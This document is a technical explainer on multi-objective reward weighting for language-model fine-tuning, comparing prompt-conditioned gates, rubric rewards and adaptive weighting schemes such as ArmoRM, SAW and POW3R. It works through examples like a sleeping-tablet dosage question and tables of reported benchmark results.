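Each $\lambda_k$ is chosen so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of rated responses. The $\lambda_k$ are constants, but the total length penalty still varies with the prompt because the gate's weights do, and a developer who inspects only those weights would miss this. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, each point of verbosity lowers the total score by 0.55. With the weights reversed, it lowers the score by 0.15.

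The gate is a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, which comes to about 6.3 million parameters. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and its output passes through a softmax, which makes the 19 weights positive and makes them sum to one. The gate needs no extra pass through the large network, because Llama-3 processes the prompt before the response and has already computed this hidden state. The final score is

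$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

where $g(x)$ is the gate's output.

Wang and colleagues then freeze everything except the gate and train it on ten datasets of human and model preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both responses in a pair share a prompt and therefore share their weights, so the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(c\,\sum_k g_k(x)\,\big[r'_k(x,y^+) - r'_k(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

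Here $c$ is a scaling factor, which training also adjusts. The formula is the same logistic regression a developer can use to fit constant weights, except that a function of the prompt replaces the constants.

The two-objective examples, ignoring the length correction, show what the gate learns from. On the tablet question, the preferred careful answer is 0.3 lower on helpfulness and 0.6 higher on safety than the bare number, so shifting weight to safety reduces the loss. On the calculus exercise, the preferred worked solution is 0.3 higher on helpfulness and 0.1 lower on safety, so shifting weight to helpfulness reduces the loss. On the poison exercise, the preferred response is 0.3 higher on helpfulness and 0.7 lower on safety, so shifting weight to helpfulness reduces the loss even more. The gate only has to learn to recognise similar prompts from the hidden state, and nobody has to label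 them as risky or harmless.

Putting all the weight on one reward always fits a single preference pair best, however, and for the tablet pair that reward is safety. The gate learns intermediate weights when pairs favor different rewards on prompts that it treats alike.

This procedure takes little compute. Wang and colleagues save the hidden states once, fit the 19 scores on an ordinary processor, and train the gate for 10,000 steps on a single A6000 GPU. They took the ratings and preferences, which are expensive to collect, from existing datasets. A developer can use the resulting score in place of any other reward, keeping all of ArmoRM frozen while the language model trains.

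### An adapter trained on reward scores

The Preference Orchestrator of Liu and colleagues also outputs a weight for each objective, but it is a separate model. They fine-tune xlm-roberta-base, a small multilingual text encoder, to predict the weights from the prompt. The reward models already exist and don't change.

The targets for this prediction come from the reward models too. Liu and colleagues take the response that people preferred, score it on every objective, and pass the scores through a softmax:

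$$w^*_k = \frac{\exp\big(r_k(x,y^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(r_j(x,y^+)/\tau\big)}$$

The reasoning is that people preferred the response because it balanced different qualities well, so its scores should show which qualities mattered. A preferred answer to a technical question might score highly on accuracy, and a preferred story on creativity. The method therefore treats a high score as a sign of importance, even though the level of a reward model's scores on a given prompt is arbitrary.

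At the Orchestrator's temperature, $\tau = 0.1$, the careful tablet answer (0.6 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety) gives target weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The worked calculus solution scores 0.9 on both and gives equal weights. The Orchestrator does not use the rejected answer. ArmoRM's gate does, so it would learn from the same calculus exercise to favour helpfulness, because the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one on helpfulness but not on safety.

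Small differences in score produce large differences in weight at this temperature. A gap of 0.3 makes one weight 20 times the other, and a gap of 1 makes it about 22,000 times as large. If the developer first rescales each reward to a standard deviation of one, as in Rewards-in-Context, many of the targets will put nearly all the weight on one objective.

The adapter softens these targets by averaging over similar prompts. Its loss is the KL divergence from its predicted weights to the targets:

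$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\psi(x_i)\,\|\,w^*_i\big)$$

If the adapter cannot distinguish the calculus exercise from the tablet question, it has to give them the same weights. The weights that minimise this loss are the softmax of the average scores. Those averages are 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, which give weights of 0.18 and 0.82. Averaging the two targets would instead give 0.27 and 0.73.

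Liu and colleagues use the trained adapter in two ways. The first is in reinforcement learning, where they replace the fixed weight vector in the KL-regularised objective with the adapter's output for each prompt. PPO updates only the language model, not the adapter or the reward models. They train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, using rewards for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. After training, users only have to type their prompts, and the adapter is no longer needed.

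The adapter's other use is in a steerable model that reads its weights as text after the prompt. Liu and colleagues first score the responses in an existing dataset, convert each response's scores into weights with the same softmax, and append the weights to the prompt, each preceded by a marker for its objective. They train the model for 10,000 steps to reproduce the response from this input. They then run two rounds of online training, each with 5,000 sampled prompts, in which the adapter supplies the weights that earlier methods drew at random. Users of the finished model can supply their own weights or accept the adapter's, so here the adapter is still needed after training.

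The softmax discards the overall level of the scores because it depends only on the gap between them. A response that scores 0.6 and 0.9 on two objectives gets the same weights as one that scores 0.1 and 0.4. In the first stage, the appended numbers therefore indicate which objective a response did better on, but not whether the response was any good. The target scores in Rewards-in-Context indicate both.

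Inferring weights from the prompt adds a modest amount of computation. It requires one small encoder and a score from every reward model for every preferred response. For a dialogue dataset with 160,000 prompts and three reward models, that is 480,000 scores. The steerable version needs scores for its training responses anyway.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same authors, trains both the language model and a small network that predicts preference weights from the prompt. The language model generates responses under the predicted weights. The method then freezes the weight network and trains the language model to reproduce the highest-scoring responses. Next, it freezes the language model and updates the weight network, both to make those responses more probable and to move the predicted weights towards a softmax of each response's rewards.

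The Orchestrator at least starts from a response that people preferred. Meta-Aligner takes its targets from the model's own responses, so human choices enter only through the reward models. Its update also encourages weights that Xu and colleagues describe as easy for the current model to interpret and use, but those weights may not suit the prompt.

Xu and colleagues condition the language model on the weights in an unusual way. A small network turns the weights into a vector, which is added to the model's last hidden state just before the output layer. This vector is the same at every position in the response, so changing the weights for a given prompt multiplies the odds of one word against another by the same factor throughout the response. That is enough to make a model more apologetic or more cheerful, but it seems a blunt way to make it include a warning about alcohol at the right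 point. The extra networks are lightweight, but the two kinds of update have to alternate throughout training.

### Weights chosen by a language model

Wen and colleagues state explicitly when safety should prevail, which neither ArmoRM nor the Orchestrator does, and have GPT-4o apply the rule. They collect answers to questions about images from six models, and GPT-4o scores each answer from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and on harmlessness. It also picks one of five pairs of weights. A harmless query gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a mostly harmless one gets 0.7 and 0.3, and a grey area in which the answers present a real dilemma gets equal weights. A clearly risky query gets 0.3 and 0.7, and an explicitly dangerous request gets 0 and 1.

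GPT-4o does this five times with the answers in a different order. Wen and colleagues take the most common scores, but they found that taking the most common weights led the reward model to overfit to a fixed vector. They therefore move each pair of weights a random distance towards a target, and the distance tends to be larger when the five rounds agree much more about one objective than about the other. The target depends on which objective has the more consistent scores:

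- If the weights favour the more consistent objective, the target gives it all the weight.
- If they favour the less consistent objective, the target is equal weights.
- Weights that are already equal stay as they are.

For example, suppose a query has weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the five rounds agree on how helpful an answer is but not on how harmful it is. The target weights are then 1 and 0, and moving 40 per cent of the way there gives 0.82 and 0.18. This seems wrong for safety, because doubt about whether an answer is harmful has reduced the weight on harmlessness, when a cautious developer might want to increase it. And because the adjustment depends on each answer's scores and on chance, two answers to the same question can get different weights.

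Wen and colleagues use the weights to calculate a weighted score for each answer, then train a reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score. They train all three outputs and the underlying network together on a mixture of comparisons and numerical scores. GRPO then uses only the weighted score to train the language model. The reward model doesn't output the weights, and its weighted score need not be a weighted sum of the other two outputs, so an auditor can't read off the rate at which it trades helpfulness for safety on a given query, whereas an auditor of ArmoRM can at least print the gate's weights.

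Wen and colleagues address a problem that text-only gates don't have, which is that the same words can be harmless with one picture and dangerous with another. The image encoder therefore has to detect the danger. Before any reinforcement learning, they train the encoder to place pictures with the same risk level close together, then train the whole model on questions about what could go wrong in a picture.

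This method costs much more than training a gate on stored hidden states. The final dataset has 122,961 labelled answers, which implies roughly 100,000 calls to GPT-4o at six answers per call and five rounds. The training runs used 16 A100 GPUs.

### Weights that depend on the response

Zhao and colleagues also describe their weights as prompt-dependent, but their weights depend on the response as well. Their gate, called the Conductor, is a single linear layer. It reads the language model's last hidden state after the model has processed both the prompt and the response. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore get different weights by design. (*MAESTRO* is also the name of an unrelated method in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which writes user-specified weights into the prompt as text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".)

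The Conductor outputs probabilities for a set of modes, each of which emphasises different rewards. The five rewards measure how predictable the reasoning is, whether the format is valid, how varied the model's word choices are, how long the response is, and how highly a pretrained reward model rates it. For each response in a GRPO group, training samples a mode from the Conductor's probabilities and uses its weights to calculate the response's reward. GRPO then computes the advantages as usual and updates the language model.

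The same advantages train the Conductor. Leaving out a term that keeps the probabilities spread out, the update is the average over responses of

$$A_i\,\nabla \log p(m_i \mid h_i)$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, $h_i$ is its hidden state, $m_i$ is its mode, $p$ is the probability that the Conductor gives to that mode, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the Conductor's parameters. If a response did better than the rest of its group, its mode becomes more likely for similar responses.

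The weights can't be a function of the prompt alone. If every response in a group had the same $h$ and the same mode, the gradient term would be identical for all of them, and because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the update would cancel. Zhao and colleagues get a usable signal by giving the responses different modes and letting the modes compete.

But this competition rewards the Conductor for choosing whichever mode gives each response the highest score. Take two modes, one with all the weight on helpfulness and one with all of it on safety. If the helpfulness mode is drawn for both tablet answers, the bare number scores 0.9 and the careful answer 0.6. The update then makes the helpfulness mode more likely for bare numbers and less likely for careful answers. Once the Conductor assigns the helpfulness mode to the bare number and the safety mode to the careful answer, both score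 0.9 and the reward no longer favors either. The term that spreads out the probabilities works against this outcome, but the update contains no label or human choice indicating what the question called for.

The Conductor adds very little computation. With five modes and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 20,000 parameters, and it uses hidden states from the language model already being trained. The pretrained reward model stays frozen. Zhao and colleagues store the hidden states, modes and advantages during GRPO and update the Conductor from them periodically, because updating it together with the language model could be unstable.

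### Rubrics written for each prompt

All these methods choose weights for a fixed list of objectives, but a rubric can change the objectives too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model receives a question and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, each with a title, a description and a weight. The criteria fall into four categories: Essential (critical facts and safety checks), Important (key reasoning and completeness), Optional (style or extra depth) and Pitfall (common mistakes). The instructions suggest an Optional criterion for conciseness if brevity is valued, so the trade-off between brevity and safety is explicit for each question.

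During training, a second language model, the verifier, judges whether the response meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula for the reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and the response earns their points by avoiding those faults.

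A rubric for the tablet question might give 5 points for stating the labelled dose, 3 for warning about alcohol, and −4 for suggesting that a higher dose is harmless. The careful answer earns all 12 points, including 4 for avoiding that fault, and a reward of 1. The bare number, if correct, earns 9 points and a reward of 0.75. An empty answer still earns a reward of 0.33 for not encouraging an overdose, but this does no harm under GRPO if every response in the group avoids the fault.

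An answer that states the dose and warns about alcohol but also encourages an overdose would earn 0.67. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which applies rubrics to questions about images, is stricter. It gives the positive criteria weights that sum to one and combines their total with a separate reward for a correct final answer. A confirmed Pitfall violation cancels both the total and the reward. The rubric is therefore more than a weighted sum, because good marks elsewhere cannot compensate for a violation.

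Mathematically, a rubric is a form of prompt-conditioned weighting. If all the criteria written for any prompt were put in a single list, the rubric for the tablet question would give weight to three of them and zero to the thousands of others. But a gate can only reweight existing scores, whereas a new rubric can add a criterion, like the alcohol warning, that no general safety score measures separately. If a model trained on rubrics beats one trained on fixed weights, the improvement may therefore come from better criteria rather than better weights. To test this, a developer could keep each prompt's criteria and compare the rubric's weights with equal weights.

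The person or model that writes the rubric sets the weights, and both the rubric and the verifier can stay fixed while the language model trains. At 15 minutes per rubric, an expert would need 5,000 hours to write rubrics for 20,000 prompts. A language model is far cheaper, but its weights are only as good as its judgement about the question. The verifier has to run throughout training. With ten criteria and eight responses per prompt, it makes 80 judgements per prompt in each pass through the data. Its mistakes directly affect the reward, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* checks candidate verifiers against the majority vote of a panel of reference judges, on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

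## Weights computed from training statistics

Some researchers, including Lu and colleagues, recompute the weights during training, from gradients or from the rewards, to favor objectives the model can still improve on. Objectives stop improving at different times. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one objective at a time, its responses reached their shortest length after about 165 steps, while clarity peaked after step 240. With fixed weights, an objective that has stopped improving keeps its share of the reward, which they regard as wasted effort.

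This argument is about how quickly a model learns, so a developer could accept it and still believe that a point of safety is worth the same amount of helpfulness on every prompt.

### Weights from gradients

The first method of Lu and colleagues starts by computing a separate gradient $\nabla J_k$ for each objective, which is the change in the model's parameters that raises that objective fastest. It then updates the weights:

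$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \exp(\eta I_i/\mu)}{\sum_k w_k \exp(\eta I_k/\mu)}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how far the weights move in one step. The inner product $I_i$ is large if objective $i$ has a large gradient, or if improving it also improves the others. Suppose two objectives have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), so the inner products are 4 and 1. With $\eta/\mu = 0.5$, equal weights become 0.82 and 0.18. Every prompt in the batch gets these new weights.

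The rule is derived by finding the weights that would make the next step raise the unweighted sum of the objectives the most. The goal therefore counts all objectives equally, and the changing weights are only a way of reaching it faster. In the example, the new weights raise the sum by 3.45 times the learning rate, compared with 2.5 times for equal weights, but they also make the step 47 per cent longer. For steps of the same length, equal weights do slightly better, because a sum rises fastest along its own gradient. A higher learning rate might therefore provide some of the rule's benefit.

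Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded. If no gradient is longer than $C$, and the values of $\eta/\mu$ over the whole run add up to $\ell$, then

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} \le \frac{w_i^{(0)}}{w_j^{(0)}}\,\exp(2KC^2\ell)$$

where $w^{(0)}$ are the starting weights and $K$ is the number of objectives. No weight can fall all the way to zero. The bound is loose, though. With three objectives and $C = 1$, it allows a ratio of about 400 if $\ell = 1$ and about 66 million if $\ell = 3$.

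The proof uses only the size of the gradients, so it would also hold for a rule that shifted weight to the wrong objectives. It gives no guarantee about the trained model, although Lu and colleagues write that the weights converge to a "valid multi-objective equilibrium". The assumption that the step sizes have a finite sum also forces the weights to converge, so a long enough run ends as training with fixed weights.

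### Scaling every reward at once

The second method takes its weights from the developer and never changes the balance between them. After each step, it tests the model on validation problems and keeps a list of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats. The hypervolume of this list is the volume of the region of outcomes that at least one checkpoint matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. If a new checkpoint increases the hypervolume by $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$, the method multiplies every reward in the next step by

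$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV})$$

Suppose two earlier checkpoints scored (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7). Together they cover an area of 0.47, measured from (0, 0). A new checkpoint at (0.7, 0.6) adds 0.04 to that area, so the factor is 0.56. It would be 0.5 if the checkpoint added nothing.

GRPO's normalisation cancels this factor, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, as Wang and colleagues also note in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. If the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising, the factor could still change the strength of the penalty, but not the balance between objectives. In their usual forms, REINFORCE and RLOO don't divide by the standard deviation, so they keep the factor, which acts like a temporary change in the learning rate.

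Lu and colleagues nevertheless report different GRPO results with and without the factor. With weights that favour accuracy, accuracy was higher with the factor than without it (0.850 versus 0.832) and average length was lower (619 versus 701 tokens). With weights that favour short, clear responses, average length was higher with the factor (731 versus 650 tokens). If the factor cancels, these differences are mostly ordinary variation between runs, and they help show how large a difference elsewhere in the results could arise the same way.

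### Fixed weights under two sets of optimiser settings

In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues train Qwen3-8B on problems from Math500. The accuracy reward checks the final answer, the conciseness reward compares the response's length with the average length of earlier ones, and the clarity reward checks for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". The three sets of fixed weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 (accuracy-focused), one third each (balanced), and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 (efficiency-focused). Each reported figure is an average over all the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front, so it doesn't describe any single model.

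With GRPO, the gradient-based method reached an accuracy of 0.836, used 650 tokens per response, and scored 0.980 on clarity. In the same experiment, the three fixed settings had accuracies of 0.830 to 0.836 but used 831 to 861 tokens and scored 0.948 to 0.960 on clarity. The saving of at least 180 tokens exceeds the yardstick.

But the fixed weights did much better in the hypervolume experiment, which used different optimiser settings. Lu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in that experiment and left on clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model. In the gradient-based experiment, they lowered the learning rate during training and effectively turned clipping off. The table gives accuracy, tokens and clarity, and both fixed columns use efficiency-focused weights.

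| Algorithm | Gradient-based weights | Fixed weights, same settings | Fixed weights, hypervolume settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

Under GRPO, the adaptive method's lead shrinks to 0.01 in clarity. Under RLOO, the fixed weights in the last column gave shorter and more accurate responses. Under REINFORCE, they reduced accuracy somewhat but nearly halved the length and improved clarity, although that figure comes from the fastest-converging of three runs. These results suggest that the optimiser settings matter at least as much as the weights, but they don't establish that fixed weights are better, because the experiments differ in several settings at once.

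Lu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from further experiments, in which both of their methods and the fixed baseline used the same constant learning rate. The experiments covered algebra problems, database queries that have to resist injection attacks, and three other models. In their plots, the gradient-based method generally had the best trade-offs. It helped little with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shortening responses reduced accuracy, although developers most need good weights when goals conflict like this.

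A GRPO run on eight H200 GPUs also took longer with the gradient-based method (24 hours) than with the hypervolume method (14 hours). However, the gradient-based method reached its Pareto front about six steps sooner than fixed weights on average.

During training, the conciseness weight quickly fell to about 0.2, lower than in any of the three fixed settings, while the accuracy weight kept rising. A useful control would be to average the weights over an adaptive run and train a new model with those averages from the start. If the new model did as well, changing the weights during training would have added nothing.

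### Can a weighted sum miss part of the Pareto front?

Lu and colleagues also argue that changing the weights during training helps a model reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards, which fixed weights miss.

Mixing responses at random can fill in such a curve. If the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, every mixture is available, so the set of attainable average rewards is convex, and every point on its front has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. (On a flat stretch of the front, several points tie for the same weights.)

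A limited model may be unable to represent the right mixture of outputs. For example, a toy model writes two letters, each A with probability $p$ and otherwise B, regardless of the previous letter. AA receives rewards of (1, 0), BB receives (0, 1), and any other output receives (0, 0). The average rewards are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, which trace a curve that bends toward the origin, and $p = 0.5$ gives only (0.25, 0.25). For any fixed weights, the weighted sum is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$.

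A model that remembers its first letter could write AA half the time and BB half the time, averaging (0.5, 0.5). Language models take account of what they have already written, which should make large gaps less common, but a network with finitely many parameters can still have some.

The gradient-based rule doesn't help in the toy case. At $p = 0.6$, raising $p$ improves the first reward at a rate of 1.2 and worsens the second at a rate of 0.8. The inner products are 0.48 and −0.32, so the rule shifts weight towards the first objective, which is already ahead, and pushes $p$ towards 1. The rule's derivation implies this result, because the unweighted sum is also highest at the extremes of $p$.

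The experiments also don't show that the adaptive method reached points that weighted sums can't. Lu and colleagues emphasise cases where it beats fixed weights on every objective. But an outcome that is better on every objective also has a higher weighted sum, whatever the (positive) weights. The run with fixed weights had therefore failed to maximise its weighted sum, and a longer run or a better optimiser might have fixed that. These results support the claim about learning speed, but they don't support the claim about the shape of the Pareto front.

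### Weights from the rewards in a batch

Reward statistics are a much cheaper guide to what the model still has to learn, because they need no extra gradients. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, weight each objective by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores across the batch divided by their mean:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j/\mu_j}$$

If 90 per cent of the responses have a valid format and 20 per cent are correct, the coefficients of variation are 0.33 and 2, and the weights are 0.14 and 0.86. SAW gives format less weight on the reasoning that once nearly all responses score the same on an objective, the remaining differences are mostly noise. GDPO normalises each objective separately, which magnifies that noise to the size of a real difference. SAW can adjust either the raw rewards in GRPO or the normalised ones in GDPO, and a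 developer can multiply its weights by fixed weights that express priorities.

Dividing by the mean makes the weight independent of a reward's scale but not of its zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. He et al. shift rewards that can be negative so that their lowest possible value is close to zero. In their tool-calling task, correctness ranges from −3 to 3. If its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, the shift lowers its coefficient of variation from 0.5 to 0.2. For a reward model with no known minimum, they suggest using the lowest score in the batch, so a single response with a very low score could change the weights.

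SAW's gains on that task were small. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage points over GRPO and 0.2 points over GDPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.0 points, respectively. SAW also scored slightly higher than a gradient-based method in all four comparisons. The figures are averages over four evaluation runs, which reduces noise in testing but not the variation between training runs.

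The method of Wang and colleagues uses how close each objective's average score is to its maximum. If $s_k$ is the average score in the batch, as a fraction of the possible range, the weight becomes

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

and multiplies the separately normalised reward. The exponent $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO. For the batch with 90 per cent valid formats and 20 per cent correct answers, $\gamma = 0.75$ gives weights of 0.17 and 0.83, close to SAW's.

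Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to give correct and short answers, running each method three times. The last column is the sum of the two rewards.

| Method | Correctness | Length reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.437 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 0.476 | 0.986 | 1.462 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 |
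| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.540 | 0.899 | 1.439 |

Correctness differs by up to nine percentage points, but the sums are within 2 per cent of one another. The adaptive methods mostly gave up some brevity for correctness. A developer might get the same result using GDPO with a smaller length weight, but that comparison is missing here. The weight might need a drastic cut, since modest reductions changed little in the original GDPO experiments.

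On four mathematics benchmarks, the saturation-aware method with $\gamma = 0.75$ averaged 49.9 per cent, compared with 47.4 for SAW. The answers were almost exactly the same length, so extra length can't explain the difference. But the comparison uses two training runs for one method and three for the other, with standard deviations of about two points. The original model scored 47.8 per cent using more than twice as many tokens, so the training mainly made the answers shorter.

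An unreliable scorer can make an objective appear unmet when it has been met. Suppose every response deserves full marks for length, but the scorer wrongly gives 30 per cent of them zero. The average is then 0.7, and with $\gamma = 0.75$ the length objective keeps 41 per cent of its weight when it should have none. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of error by zeroing about 30 per cent of length rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Compared with uncorrupted runs, correctness fell by 2.1 percentage points with $\gamma = 0.75$, 2.3 with SAW and 5.9 with GDPO. Each method was run only once, but the results give no sign that these two adaptive rules are more sensitive to such errors than fixed weights.

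A more serious problem is that a batch average can hide the prompts that matter. A batch might contain nineteen maths exercises, on which every answer is perfectly safe, and the question about sleeping tablets, where the bare number scores 0.3 for safety and the careful answer 0.9. The maths exercises raise average safety to 0.98. If average helpfulness is 0.75, then $\gamma = 0.75$ turns equal weights into 0.87 for helpfulness and 0.13 for safety, and training favours the bare number on the tablet question.

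### Weights from the responses to one prompt

A developer can avoid that problem by computing the weights separately for each prompt, from the group of responses that GRPO has already sampled. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this with POW3R in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, and Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *MatrixReward*. Both methods start from rubrics written for each prompt.

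| Method | Statistic | Computed from | Can weights differ between prompts at the same step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Inner products of gradients | Training batch | No |
| Hypervolume | Progress of the Pareto front | Validation set | No, and the balance never changes |
| SAW | Spread of scores divided by their mean | Training batch | No |
| Saturation-aware | Distance of the average from the maximum | Training batch | No |
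| POW3R | Variation in pass-or-fail verdicts | Responses to one prompt | Yes |
| MatrixReward | Variation and overlap between criteria | Responses to one prompt | Yes |

These statistics describe the model's answers, not what the prompt requires. A gate gives a prompt the same weights whenever it appears. POW3R and MatrixReward can give it different weights as the model improves, or only because the model sampled different responses. Both methods get their information about importance from the weights already written in the rubric.

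POW3R keeps those written weights as the standard for evaluation and changes only the training reward, to concentrate on criteria from which the current model can learn. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the calculation. The criteria fall into categories, and response $i$ gets a score for each category $C$:

$$S_i(C) = \frac{\sum_{j\in C} v_j\, g_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in C} v_j}, \qquad v_j = \alpha_j w_j$$

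Here $g_{ij}$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the written weight. The reward is the average of the category scores. The multiplier $\alpha_j$ depends on the standard deviation of the verdicts across the group. POW3R smooths it with a moving average and keeps it within fixed limits. A related method, DIVA, uses the variance of the verdicts instead of the written weights.

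Suppose that seven of eight responses to the tablet question state the right dose, which has a written weight of 5, and four warn about alcohol, which has a written weight of 3. Under the written weights, a response with only the right dose would beat one with only the warning by 5 to 3. If POW3R's multipliers equalled the standard deviations, and both criteria were in the same category, the right dose would win by only 1.65 to 1.50. Under DIVA, the warning would win by 0.25 to 0.11. A wrong dose is the worse mistake, although the model needs more practice at giving the warning.

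*CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents, gives more weight to criteria that the model often fails. This rule gives a large weight to a criterion that one response in eight meets, whereas POW3R's multiplier is highest for a criterion that half of the responses meet. Around step 110, the model trained with reweighting scored about 0.75 on the evaluation set, compared with 0.70 without reweighting. If every response fails a criterion, no weight can help, because GRPO has no successful response to reinforce.

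MatrixReward uses a judge model to compare every pair of responses on each criterion. A response's score on a criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A criterion gets more weight if its scores vary widely, and less if they closely track the scores on other criteria, which reduces double counting. Shen and colleagues then mix the calculated weights with the written ones.

The mixing can change the weights very little. For a request for a love poem, it changed the written weights from 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.29, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.20. The method also replaces the weighted sum with a measure of how far each response is from the best and worst scores in the group, so the reward depends on the response's whole pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

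Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts and averaged its scores on four benchmarks of open-ended questions. They also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.02 |
| Written weights only | 60.24 |
| Half written, half calculated weights | 62.04 |
| Written and calculated weights multiplied together | 59.98 |
| Ordinary weighted sum of win rates | 59.83 |
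| Separate scores instead of pairwise comparisons | 57.86 |

The calculated weights added 2.8 points to a version that already had prompt-specific criteria and weights. This comparison isolates the effect of reweighting better than most, though it didn't include equal weights. Multiplying the calculated and written weights together did worse than using the written weights alone. Pairwise comparison made a bigger difference than the weights, but the full method makes 112 calls to the judge for each group of eight responses, compared with eight for ordinary scoring. The same judge model also scored the benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect its biases.

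Shen and colleagues also tested SAW and POW3R on these prompts. They had to compute SAW's weights within each group, because criteria written for different questions can't share a batch average. SAW scored higher than GDPO with Qwen3-8B (57.4 compared with 55.6) but lower with Qwen2.5-7B (36.3 compared with 38.3). POW3R scored lower than GDPO with both models, at 53.0 and 35.3. Shen and colleagues adapted both methods themselves and had designed a competing one, so the original versions might do better.

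## Whether the goal is average reward or the right trade-off on each prompt

Whether prompt-conditioned weights can help depends partly on what the developer wants to maximise. A developer who wants the highest average helpfulness for a given average safety should use constant weights, however much the prompts differ. But if the developer thinks a point of safety is worth more on some prompts than on others, constant weights will usually give a worse result by that standard.

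### Why averages call for one exchange rate

Suppose a model receives two prompts, one about removing a stain and one about combining two medicines. For each prompt, it can give an answer with any safety level $s$ from 0 to 1, and the most helpful answer at that level has a helpfulness score of $1 - s^2$. Raising safety slightly above 0 barely reduces helpfulness, but each further increase of the same size reduces it more.

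If training values a point of safety at $v$ points of helpfulness, the best answer maximises $1 - s^2 + vs$, which gives $s = v/2$. An exchange rate of $v = 1$ on both prompts gives safety of 0.5 and helpfulness of 0.75 on each. With a rate of 0.4 for the stain question and 1.6 for the medicine question, safety becomes 0.2 and 0.8, and helpfulness becomes 0.96 and 0.36. Average safety is still 0.5, but average helpfulness falls to 0.66.

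Because the two rates differ, average helpfulness can rise while average safety stays the same. Raising the safety of the stain answer by 0.01 lowers its helpfulness by about 0.004 points, and lowering the safety of the medicine answer by 0.01 raises its helpfulness by about 0.016. Such trades keep raising average helpfulness until the two rates are equal.

The proof holds for curves of any shape. A policy that maximises helpfulness plus $v$ times safety on every prompt also maximises the average of that sum. No other policy can have the same average safety and higher average helpfulness, because its average sum would then be higher. With a KL penalty, the same reasoning applies to any two policies with the same average KL divergence from the reference model.

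Economists make the same argument about pollution. A government that wants to cut total emissions as cheaply as possible charges every factory the same price per tonne, and the factories that can cut cheaply then cut the most. Similarly, using the same exchange rate between rewards on every prompt can still produce answers that are not equally safe.

Varying the rate does no harm if the chosen answers stay the same. In the original calculus and tablet examples, any safety weight between one third and three quarters selected the same two answers, so a gate that stayed within that range would lose nothing. The argument also applies only to the best possible policy for each set of weights, which a real training run may fall well short of.

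### When safety is worth more on some prompts

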